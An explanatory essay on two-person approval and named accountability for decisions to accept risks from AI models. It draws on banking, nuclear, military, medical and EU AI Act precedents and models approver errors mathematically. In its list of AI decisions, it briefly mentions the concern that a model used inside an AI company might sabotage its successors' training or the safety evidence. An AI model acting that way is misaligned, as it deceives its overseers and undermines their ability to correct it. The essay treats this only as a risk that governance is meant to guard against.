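# Two-person approval and named accountability for accepting risks from AI systems

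## What it means to accept a risk from an AI system

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite a stated risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Banks and armed forces have long made such decisions, and companies that develop advanced AI systems now make them about their models. Some organisations and laws require two people to approve certain decisions, or make one named senior person accountable for the outcome.

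Suppose a developer has finished a language model and wants to sell it. Its testers asked the model for help making a biological weapon, and the results do not rule out that it would give real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree. Engineers then added filters to block dangerous answers. Outside testers now find such answers much harder to get, though a few still succeed. Another three months of work would probably cut the risk further, but would delay a product that many people would use for harmless purposes. The company cannot truthfully say that the model carries no risk, so someone has to decide whether to release it anyway.

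### From hazard to acceptance

The hazard here is that people could use the model's knowledge of weapons to do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risks, covers almost exactly this case. It lists safeguards including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who report ways around the filters. The company expects these safeguards to stop individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

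Residual risk is the danger that remains once all the safeguards are in place. Estimating it is mostly technical work. Testers measure what the model can do, others try to defeat the filters, and analysts judge how many people might succeed and how much harm they could cause. Deciding that this risk is tolerable is a different kind of judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call such judgements unavoidably value-laden because they settle how much danger a society should bear for the sake of a useful product. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic analyses the residual risk from each threat, then explains separately whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

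Requiring a developer to reduce risk as much as it can may not remove the value judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. Such a rule is attractive because it denies developers an easy excuse. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe problems that arose when European regulators read the same words strictly for medical devices. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. Those manufacturers were still deciding how much risk was tolerable, but their reasoning was no longer in the file that the certifier reads.

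Accepting a risk is one of several ways to respond to it. *Risk response*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring the risk. The developer in the example could mitigate the risk by strengthening the filters, or avoid it by not releasing the model. It could also transfer some of the financial loss to an insurer, but that would do little for the people a weapon might hurt.

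A company accepts a risk from an AI system when someone with the authority to do so considers the risk and decides to proceed. If a tester mentions a weakness to a manager who has no power over the release, neither of them has accepted the risk on the company's behalf. An overlooked risk can look identical to an accepted one from outside, since the same model is released with the same filters, so acceptance needs to be documented. The acceptance record is a signed statement of the risk, the people who accepted it, the evidence they relied on, the conditions they set and the date their acceptance expires.

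The wording of the risk also matters. An executive might sign a statement that the model could help a small number of people build a weapon, or that it adds little to the danger from competitors' models. Both could be true of the same model, but the second is much easier to sign. Anthropic calls the second kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, and commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. Stating the absolute risk seems better, because readers can work out the comparison from it if they know something about competitors, but can't work out the absolute risk from the comparison.

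### Who does the work, who answers for it and who checks it

The testers and engineers in the example estimate the residual risk and are responsible for the quality of that estimate, but they do not decide whether to accept the risk.

That decision belongs to the accountable executive, the named senior person who answers for a risk acceptance and its consequences. A company also needs to settle which executive may accept which risks. Role binding does this by tying the authority to accept a given class of risk to both a specified role and the person who currently holds it. Both are needed because a post can be vacant or change hands during a release, and authority tied only to a name would follow a person who moved to another job.

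The second approver, whose approval the company needs in addition to the accountable executive's, checks the decision before it is made. This check is worth little unless the second approver is independent of the first approver's incentives, authority and sources of information. Management review happens after the decision, when senior managers examine on a schedule whether accepted risks, and the process for accepting them, are still sound. Auditors may also check decisions afterwards, but they do not approve those decisions and are not accountable for them. Under the Basel Core Principles, the international standards for bank supervision published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank's board and senior management are responsible for its internal controls, and a separate audit function tests whether those controls work.

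### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Under two-person approval, a decision takes effect only if two authorised people each approve it. If the accountable executive wants to release a model and the second approver refuses, the model is not released.

Separation of duties means that different people carry out different steps. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example of a payroll office, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An AI developer could have one team run the tests, another build the filters and an executive sign the release, and still leave the decision about the risk to a single person. NIST also uses the term more broadly, counting the two-person rule as a form of separation of duties in which any authorised user can take the first action and any other authorised user the second. For AI releases, the narrower sense, which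 excludes the two-person rule, is more useful because it makes clear that people can share the work without sharing authority over the decision.

An adviser is a person or committee that can make recommendations about a decision but cannot block it, whatever their title. A safety board with eminent members and full access to the test results is still an adviser if the executive can release the model despite its objections.

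Committee voting also differs from two-person approval, in which either person can block acceptance of the risk. On a committee of five that decides by majority, a member who thinks the risk intolerable can be outvoted four to one. It can also be hard to tell later who accepted the risk, particularly if the minutes record only the result. A committee that must be unanimous is closer to two-person approval, except that more people can refuse.

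Banking vocabulary makes the confusion worse. BIS uses "four-eyes principle" to mean checks and balances in general, including segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. So when a company says it follows the four-eyes principle, it may not mean that a second person can stop a release.

Two genuine signatures may not be enough if one approver cannot judge the risk. NIST's *dual authorization* defines its subject as a system that requires the presence and actions of at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task at hand. The definition comes from storage and handling, but the requirement that each person can detect errors also suits decisions to accept AI risks. A second approver who cannot follow the test results adds little more than a name to the record.

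### The AI decisions that need acceptance

Organisations have to decide whether to accept risks from an AI system more than once, starting before its release. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and on that basis whether to proceed with developing it, making it available on the market or using it. Here, deployment means putting an AI system to use inside the organisation (internal) or for customers and the public (external). Five decisions each need a separate acceptance of risk.

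- Continuing training. A model gains abilities as it trains, sometimes before anyone has tested for them, and a thief could steal it at any point. Anthropic accordingly undertakes to explain whether benefits justify the risks of training its models as well as those of deploying them.
- Internal deployment. Staff often use a model before any customer does, and with fewer restrictions. Anthropic is concerned here with sabotage: a model in heavy use inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence about their safety. The company's Risk Reports must cover, at a minimum, any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.
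- External release. This is the decision in the opening example. It exposes the model to many more people, some of whom will try to defeat the filters.
- Publishing model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anthropic plans in detail against the theft of weights, but its policy has no procedure for publishing them, so a developer that does publish would have to write that part itself.
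- Loosening a safeguard. A company might exempt a trusted customer from a filter, or switch off some monitoring to save money. The model has not changed but the residual risk has gone up, and the existing acceptance record no longer describes it.

The last of these is probably the easiest to miss, since it can look like routine engineering. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. This is useful to outsiders, but reporting a change afterward is weaker than accepting its risk beforehand, because the company has already run the risk by the time it reports.

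Accepting the risk of one of these decisions does not carry over to the next. For example, an executive who agrees that two hundred employees may use a model under close monitoring has not accepted the risk of releasing it to the public.

### A short history of the two-person rule

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces the two-person rule, familiar from films in which two officers turn their keys to launch a missile, to the protection of money. In 1855 a British railway company carried gold towards Paris in safes with two locks each, and kept the keys apart in London and Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves copied both keys with help from inside the company. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed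 a vault. The committee was mainly concerned with liability, because a company wanted to be able to show that it had not been negligent when a customer reported a loss. By 1914 a safe-deposit company could tell a court, as a matter of ordinary practice, that its boxes opened only with the customer's key and the company's together.

The earliest nuclear document Pedersen found is a June 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy, with an attachment on locking devices for the nuclear weapons of NATO members. The first of the attachment's four aims for the locks is to guard against "an individual psychotic". Early versions of the locks, with two separate combinations, date from about 1958. It is unclear how the practice spread from banks to other fields. Pedersen suggests imitation but has no document that proves it.

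The nuclear two-person rule is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests, because it covers the handling of weapons, while one person can decide to use them. According to *Two-man rule*, a reference article on American nuclear procedures, the US Air Force's stated goal is to prevent any lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. In missile silos, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. But the authority to use the weapons comes from the president, and nobody else holds a formal veto, as *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains.

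Bank law comes closer because it applied to the people in charge. Under the Council of the European Communities' *First Council Directive of 12 December 1977* (1977), national authorities could license a bank only if at least two people effectively directed its business, both of good repute and with enough experience. The directive does not use the phrase "four eyes" or require both directors to approve each loan. But unlike the nuclear rule, it treats sole control at the top of an institution as a danger in itself.

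AI developers began to write comparable policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and in October 2024 it expanded the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy. Under the version in force since July 2026, the chief executive and that officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on the plans that depend on it. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it feared that if one developer paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. The company now asks whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, which leaves more to the judgement of the chief executive and the officer.

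## Why a second approver can help, and when it does not

Suppose the accountable executive in the opening example has read the test results and wants to release the model. Requiring a second approver will sometimes delay a product and always take up a senior person's time. There are four main reasons to think the requirement is still worthwhile.

A second approver who reviews the evidence from scratch may catch the first approver's mistakes. For example, the executive may have misread a chart, or overlooked that the outside testers spent only two days on the final version of the filters.

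Commercial pressure can sway even an executive who reads every result correctly, because a delay might mean losing three months of sales. A second approver whose pay and reputation do not depend on the launch date has less to gain from reading the results optimistically. The rule also helps the executive defend a delay to impatient investors, by truthfully saying that someone else has to agree.

A second approver also makes deliberate wrongdoing harder. An executive who wanted to hide a bad result would have to deceive or recruit that person, and either attempt might fail or leave a trace. Collusion is still possible, as the bullion robbery of 1855 showed.

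Finally, anyone who needs another person's signature has to give reasons. An executive deciding alone can act on a hunch that the filters are good enough. Explaining that hunch to a colleague who might refuse tends to expose its assumptions, such as a guess about how many people will try to defeat the filters. This helps even if the second approver always agrees, as long as the executive expects real questions.

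The other three benefits depend on the second approver refusing, or at least being likely to refuse, some releases that the executive would have approved. Some of those refusals will be mistakes.

### One approval or two

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) analysed this trade-off in general terms in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and the way an organisation combines their judgements affects which of these errors it makes. They compare two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can start a project, even if another has rejected it. Two-person approval works like a hierarchy in this sense, even if neither approver is the other's boss.

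Call a release unsafe if its residual risk is more than the company would accept if it fully understood the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two approvers passes an unsafe release with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9, and that they judge independently. Both then approve an unsafe release with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a safe one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

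| Rule | Chance of approving an unsafe release | Chance of approving a safe release |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Either of two approvers is enough | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Both approvers must agree | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Requiring both approvals cuts the chance of an unsafe release by four-fifths. It also nearly doubles the share of safe releases that the company refuses, from 10% to 19%. A team that can take a rejected release to a different executive is working under the rule in the middle row, whatever the company's policy calls it.

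Whether a second approver is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe releases are and how much harm they do. Say a company considers 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. A single approver would let through 2 unsafe releases on average and refuse 9 safe ones. Two independent approvers would let through 0.4 and refuse about 17. The company therefore refuses roughly five extra safe releases for each extra unsafe one it stops, which is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than five times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That seems likely for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, especially as a refusal often only delays the release. But if just one release in a hundred is unsafe, the company refuses about 56 extra safe releases for each extra unsafe one it stops, and requiring a second approval for every minor update starts to look excessive. A second approval also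 takes more staff time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost, and work out the best size for a committee and how much agreement it should require.

A company could also reduce unsafe releases by keeping one approver and asking for more caution, but this would probably block more safe releases than adding a second approver. Suppose an approver roughly judges how dangerous each release is, with errors that follow a bell curve, and refuses anything above a cut-off. An approver with the skill assumed above could lower the cut-off until only 4% of unsafe releases got through, but would then approve only about 65% of the safe ones. Two independent approvers would let through the same 4% while approving 81% of the safe ones, because a second assessment of the evidence adds information that a stricter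 cut-off does not.

Two well-informed approvers may disagree about how much danger a useful product justifies, and under two-person approval the more cautious of them gets their way. That may be good when the public bears the risk, but it is a separate argument from the one above about catching errors, which treats safety as a fact that approvers get right or wrong.

### Shared mistakes and relaxed approvers

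Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Let p be the chance that each approver passes an unsafe release, and r the correlation between their verdicts on unsafe releases. If r is 0, one approver's mistake tells you nothing about the other's, and if r is 1 they always agree. Then:

P(both approve) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two independent approvers would both make the mistake, and the second is the extra chance due to the correlation between their mistakes. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, three times the figure for independent approvers. For safe releases, with p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the same formula gives an approval rate of 85.5%, compared with 81% for independent approvers.

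If each approver approves with probability p and their decisions have correlation r, adding a second approver lowers the approval rate by (1 − r)·p(1 − p). At r = 0.5, the company gets half the protection and half the extra refusals that an independent second approver would provide, but the second review takes just as much time. At r = 1, the second approver always makes the same decision as the first, so the approval rate doesn't change.

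The value of r could be high because both approvers might read the same ten-page summary, hold shares in the company, or report to the same person. Some shared errors would remain even if both approvers were careful. For example, if the testers never tried the attack that works, both approvers will read a report that does not mention it.

The calculation also assumes that each person works as hard as they would alone. But an executive may skim a report, expecting the second approver to read it properly, while the second approver assumes that the executive already has. Suppose this raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 for both of them. If their errors are still independent, they will both approve an unsafe release with probability 0.16, slightly better than the single careful approver's 0.2. If r = 0.5, that probability is 0.28, and the company would be safer with one careful approver.

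When two approvers' errors are correlated, they can relax much less before the pair does worse than one careful person. That happens when p reaches about 0.45 if their errors are independent, but at about 0.31 if r = 0.5. The model does not show how much real people relax or how closely their errors match, but experiments and hospital studies give some idea.

### Bribery experiments

In the corruption literature, the four-eyes principle usually means that two people must agree, much like two-person approval. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in Munich. One player could send a bribe to an official, and the experimenter tripled the money. An official who kept the bribe could then return the favour, which gave the briber 16 units but took 4 from the official and 24 from the public. Other participants stood in for the public in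 some sessions, and a donation to Doctors without Borders did so in others. The same people played together for ten rounds.

Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. When a pair disagreed, each learned the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, after which the honest option took effect unless both wanted the corrupt one. Either official could therefore block a corrupt deal, so if the two had decided independently, pairs should have completed fewer corrupt deals than individuals.

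Pairs of officials completed more corrupt deals than single officials, who went through with 25% of possible deals. Pairs went through with 47% when each member received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. In many rounds, one member of the pair at first wanted to return the favour and the other did not. Those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal 73% of the time when each member received the full amount, and 53% when they split it. Only about 12% of the messages mentioned the harm to others, while 56% discussed how to earn more in later rounds.

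This result counts against vetoes, but the game was unusual in that a purely selfish official would take the bribe and do nothing in return. A corrupt deal therefore required officials to look past the current round and keep the briber paying. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at this kind of planning. The result therefore applies best to a company where both approvers profit from a release. Two executives with large shareholdings, for example, might be better than one at finding arguments for going ahead. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a second approver who gains nothing from the release. It also involved small sums and only 28 pairs of officials.

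Results from other experiments differ, and communication may partly explain why. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes a study in China and Germany in which groups of three could talk, and the principle again failed to reduce corruption. By contrast, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put two people on the briber's side, required both to agree to pay, and did not let them communicate. The pairs paid fewer bribes than individuals when the game was repeated, but not when they played it once.

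Horten tested the effect of communication by giving some pairs of officials 30 seconds to chat before each decided whether to accept a bribe. Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50% of the time and both members of a pair accepted 25% of the time, which is what the formula gives for independent decisions. With the chat, individual acceptance was almost the same, at 52%, but joint acceptance rose to 41%. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, close to the one in the worked example. The study was a student's seminar project that rewarded its 177 participants with snacks, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

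A larger study found that pairing made almost no difference. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) let 186 finance professionals and 222 students take any share of the money belonging to 16 other people. Each participant decided once alone and once in a pair that had to agree after a text chat. On average, they took 66.8% alone and 67.7% in pairs. The researchers analysed the data in 960 ways and found no significant effect of deciding in pairs in any of them. The study is useful because it included people from an industry where four-eyes rules are common. But no participant had the job of protecting the victims, which is much of a second approver's role.

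Executives who approve an AI release will talk to each other, and it would be foolish to stop them. Participants in these games had little to learn from discussion because they already knew what harm they were doing, but an executive may have missed something that the second approver saw. If each approver writes down a verdict before they talk, the company gets two separate judgements, still benefits from the conversation, and can see later who changed their mind.

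### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more experience with routine second checks, and many require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, looked for evidence that this works better than a check by one nurse. They found 13 studies, which varied widely in quality. Of the three good ones, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association between double-checking and errors, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

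*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), the most informative study, came a year later. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital, and recorded whether each double-check was independent or "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

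Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent, and over 92% were primed. The odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a useful reduction in errors, no effect, or a modest increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

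Where the policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, they did so for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 0.71 times the odds on the rest. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to do, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in other ways. An observational study cannot fully separate these explanations. This study also included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

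Other evidence suggests the benefit is small at best. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per thousand medications with double-checking and 2.98 without. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. Double-checking looks less effective under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had been made before the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not notice it.

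The Institute for Safe Medication Practices answered the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which defended the judicious use of independent checks but agreed that good studies were lacking. This reply is fair, since a trial of primed checks does not show that independent ones fail. But even if the idea is sound, a hospital's double-check policy is not working if 99% of the checks turn out not to be independent.

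In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report several reasons why double-checks go wrong. Two checkers may each leave responsibility to the other, junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior, and frequent repetition can make the check automatic. They also found practical obstacles, such as interruptions, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. They recommend that hospitals define an independent check, require it mainly in higher-risk situations, and provide enough staff to do it.

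Boredom should be less of a problem for executives than for nurses, who repeat the same check many times. An executive might approve only a few major releases a year. But independent judgement is harder for a second approver, who has no equivalent of the prescription that a nurse can compare a dose with. An approver who is unsure may lean more heavily on the first approver's conclusion.

Priming carries over most directly. A second approver who receives a memo headed "Recommendation: release", already signed by the accountable executive, is in much the same position as a nurse whose colleague has just read out the dose. Seniority may matter even more in a company than on a ward, particularly if the chief executive signed first.

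### Two people and one machine

Approvers of an AI release often rely on automated tests, and research on aircraft crews suggests that a second person may be little protection when those tests are wrong. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, both using automated aids. Crews were as likely as individuals to fail to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it (an omission error), and as likely to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted (a commission error). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

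In the formula, this looks like a high r or a raised p, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The analogy with AI releases is closest for omission errors. If an automated test suite fails to flag a dangerous ability, both approvers see a clean report. But they have more time than a crew in flight, so the second approver can ask a human expert to probe the model by hand, or commission a different test, before signing.

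Making people accountable might counteract the tendency to relax, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some of the pilots in a flight simulator study that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. Even so, it suggests that printing an executive's name on a form will have little effect if the executive does not feel responsible for what the form says.

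### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

The political scientist Scott Sagan developed worries like these into a general argument that adding safeguards can make an organisation less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), his article about security at nuclear facilities, describes three ways this can happen. An extra component can cause a failure that defeats the others, as when an added guard is working for the thieves. People can shirk because they expect others to do the work. And an organisation that believes it has become safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

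The first of these is less worrying for approvals than for guards. Hiring more guards increases the chance of hiring a corrupt one who will open a gate alone, whereas a corrupt second approver has only a veto and cannot release an unsafe model without the accountable executive's agreement. Every approver still needs access to sensitive test results, however, and could leak them.

In the shirking case above, two relaxed approvers with correlated errors did worse than one careful approver. Overcompensation needs a separate calculation because it changes what people submit for approval. Staff might propose riskier releases, or spend less on filters, because they trust the two approvers to stop anything dangerous. If the approvers' errors were independent, the number of unsafe proposals would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit of the second signature. If their errors were correlated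 at r = 0.5, an increase of two-thirds would be enough, which seems plausible for a company racing its competitors.

Defenders of redundancy reply that it works in some dangerous places. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and other researchers studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have few accidents given how many chances they have to fail. They found that people there constantly watched and corrected one another's work, and that juniors were expected to speak up when they saw something wrong. On this view, the problems Sagan describes are real, but good training and culture can keep them under control. This is compatible with Sagan's argument, since he claims only that redundancy can backfire.

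The disagreement then depends on whether AI developers resemble aircraft carriers, and one important difference is that developers get less practice and slower feedback. A carrier's crew lands aircraft many times a day and learns within seconds whether a check worked. Two executives might approve a handful of models a year and not find out for months, if ever, that one was unsafe. A developer could make up for some of the missing practice by giving its approvers old or invented cases, some with a serious flaw planted in the evidence, and asking each for a verdict before they confer. Their answers would also give the company a rough estimate of its own p and r, which for now it would have to guess.

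## Choosing which decisions need more than one approver

A company may change its AI systems hundreds of times a year. If it makes 400 changes and a proper second review takes half a day, the second approver would spend 200 working days a year on reviews, mostly of changes that could hardly hurt anyone, and would probably start to skim. The company therefore needs to sort its decisions beforehand by how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether anyone could undo it, and how good the evidence is.

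Severity should mean the worst credible harm with the safeguards in place, since that is the risk someone will be accepting. To estimate how many people are exposed, the company should count the people who could be harmed rather than the people who use the system. An internal model might have only 200 users, but if it helps one of them build a weapon, that weapon could harm people outside the company.

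Some easily reversed decisions have effects that are hard to undo. A developer can withdraw a public model in an afternoon, but it can't make users forget what they learned from the model.

Decisions based on weak evidence should go to more senior people, even when tests have found no problems. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework* on severe risks, OpenAI regards one round of testing as showing the minimum a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out.

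OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for several kinds of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and a tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The tier is useful to an approver, but the risk of a decision also depends on who can use the model and under what conditions. A tier 2 model is much less dangerous when twenty testers use it in an isolated laboratory than when anyone can download it.

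### MIL-STD-882E: more senior people for larger risks

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is the standard the US military uses to manage hazards in its equipment. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so whether a risk is acceptable depends largely on who that authority is. Analysts rate each hazard by severity and probability, then look up the risk level in a matrix. A briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduces the matrix.

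| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

According to the Pentagon policy quoted in another NDIA briefing, the risk level determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the head of acquisition for the whole service. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must also formally agree.

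An Air Force briefing published by NDIA (2015) explains that the people who operate and maintain equipment need to be able to block a risk acceptance they find intolerable, because they will be exposed to the danger and the officials buying the equipment will not. The users' representative must be at a level equivalent to the official accepting the risk. This is two-person approval in the full sense, with a veto for the side that has the most to lose. An AI developer has no obvious counterpart to this representative, because the people whom a biological weapon might hurt have no commander to represent them.

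A vehicle fault that could kill the driver is classed as catastrophic. If analysts call its probability "remote", the risk is Serious and needs two approvals, but if they call it "improbable", the risk is Medium and the programme manager can accept it alone. A manager in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer "improbable". Accident records limit how far anyone can understate the probability of a vehicle fault, but nobody has comparable records of people using language models to build weapons. An AI developer that copied the matrix would therefore be using its least reliable estimate, the probability, to decide how many people must approve a risk.

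The standard partly avoids this problem for software, whose chance of failure is also hard to estimate from past data. Instead of probability, analysts use how much control the software has over the hazard. Software that acts autonomously and could kill someone if it failed goes into the strictest class. If the team leaves out some of the analysis and testing required for that class, it must document the risk as High and either do the missing work or ask the most senior authority to accept the risk. AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged, and it would discourage them from skipping tests to save time.

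The severity scale needs more adjustment. A single death counts as catastrophic, and so does a loss of $10 million, which a chatbot could cause by costing ten million users a dollar each. The scale also does not distinguish one death from a million. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Those thresholds are closer to what a developer needs for its top tier.

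### Directive 3000.09: several officials, twice

The US Department of Defense has a separate approval process for autonomous weapons, which *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

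The review before development lets the officials examine a weapon's design, purpose and testing plan, and stop a bad idea before anyone has spent much on it. Before fielding, they can examine test results, training and instructions for operators, and may catch a weapon that turned out differently from its design. An AI developer could likewise hold one review before a large training run and another before deployment.

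The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, so one official can remove a requirement for three approvals. An AI developer should avoid this weakness by requiring two people to agree to any waiver.

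It is unclear how often the reviews happen. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to undergo one, and inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive. A rule that nobody triggers might still deter people from proposing dangerous weapons, or it might have the wrong threshold.

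That threshold may also be going out of date as technology changes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Any company that sorts decisions by type of product will have this problem, because new products may not fit the list.

The department did not revise the directive in 2025. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. Anyone copying the 2023 procedure should check for a newer text. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could endanger troops and allies, and asked for safeguards if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. A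 bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would put oversight of autonomous weapons into statute, so the department could not change it alone.

### Two people for a single use or a single file

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act also requires two people, but for a much narrower decision. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

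The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan at an office door. The two-person check is also not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, since a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone it to 2 December 2027.

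Article 14(5) governs individual uses of a system, so it does not require two people to approve installing the cameras or to accept the risk that they will misidentify someone. The word "separately" is valuable because nurses' double-checks were rarely independent. But two people comparing the same blurred photograph with the same watch-list picture may still make the same mistake.

Developers have a similar rule for access to model weights. In security plans from October 2024, Anthropic described multi-party authorisation, under which no one can obtain access alone. An employee would have to justify the request, confirm it with a physical security device and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and as limited as the task allowed. OpenAI also lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs.

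Requiring approval for access to a model's weights makes it harder for a dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, to copy them. The approver has to judge whether a colleague needs the weights for a particular job, and may know nothing about the model's dangers. If the chief executive decided to publish the weights, an engineer could follow every access rule while uploading them. A description of a company's access controls therefore doesn't explain who approves its releases.

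The two can still work together. A developer could set up its systems so that nobody can copy weights to the servers that run public products until both approvers have signed the acceptance record. That would make the approval rule hard to skip by accident.

### Internal deployment

Internal use should also require two approvals, even though the model stays on the company's own computers. A company might keep a model internal because it seems too dangerous to release. If only public releases required two approvals, the second approver would never review that model, even if it were writing much of the company's code.

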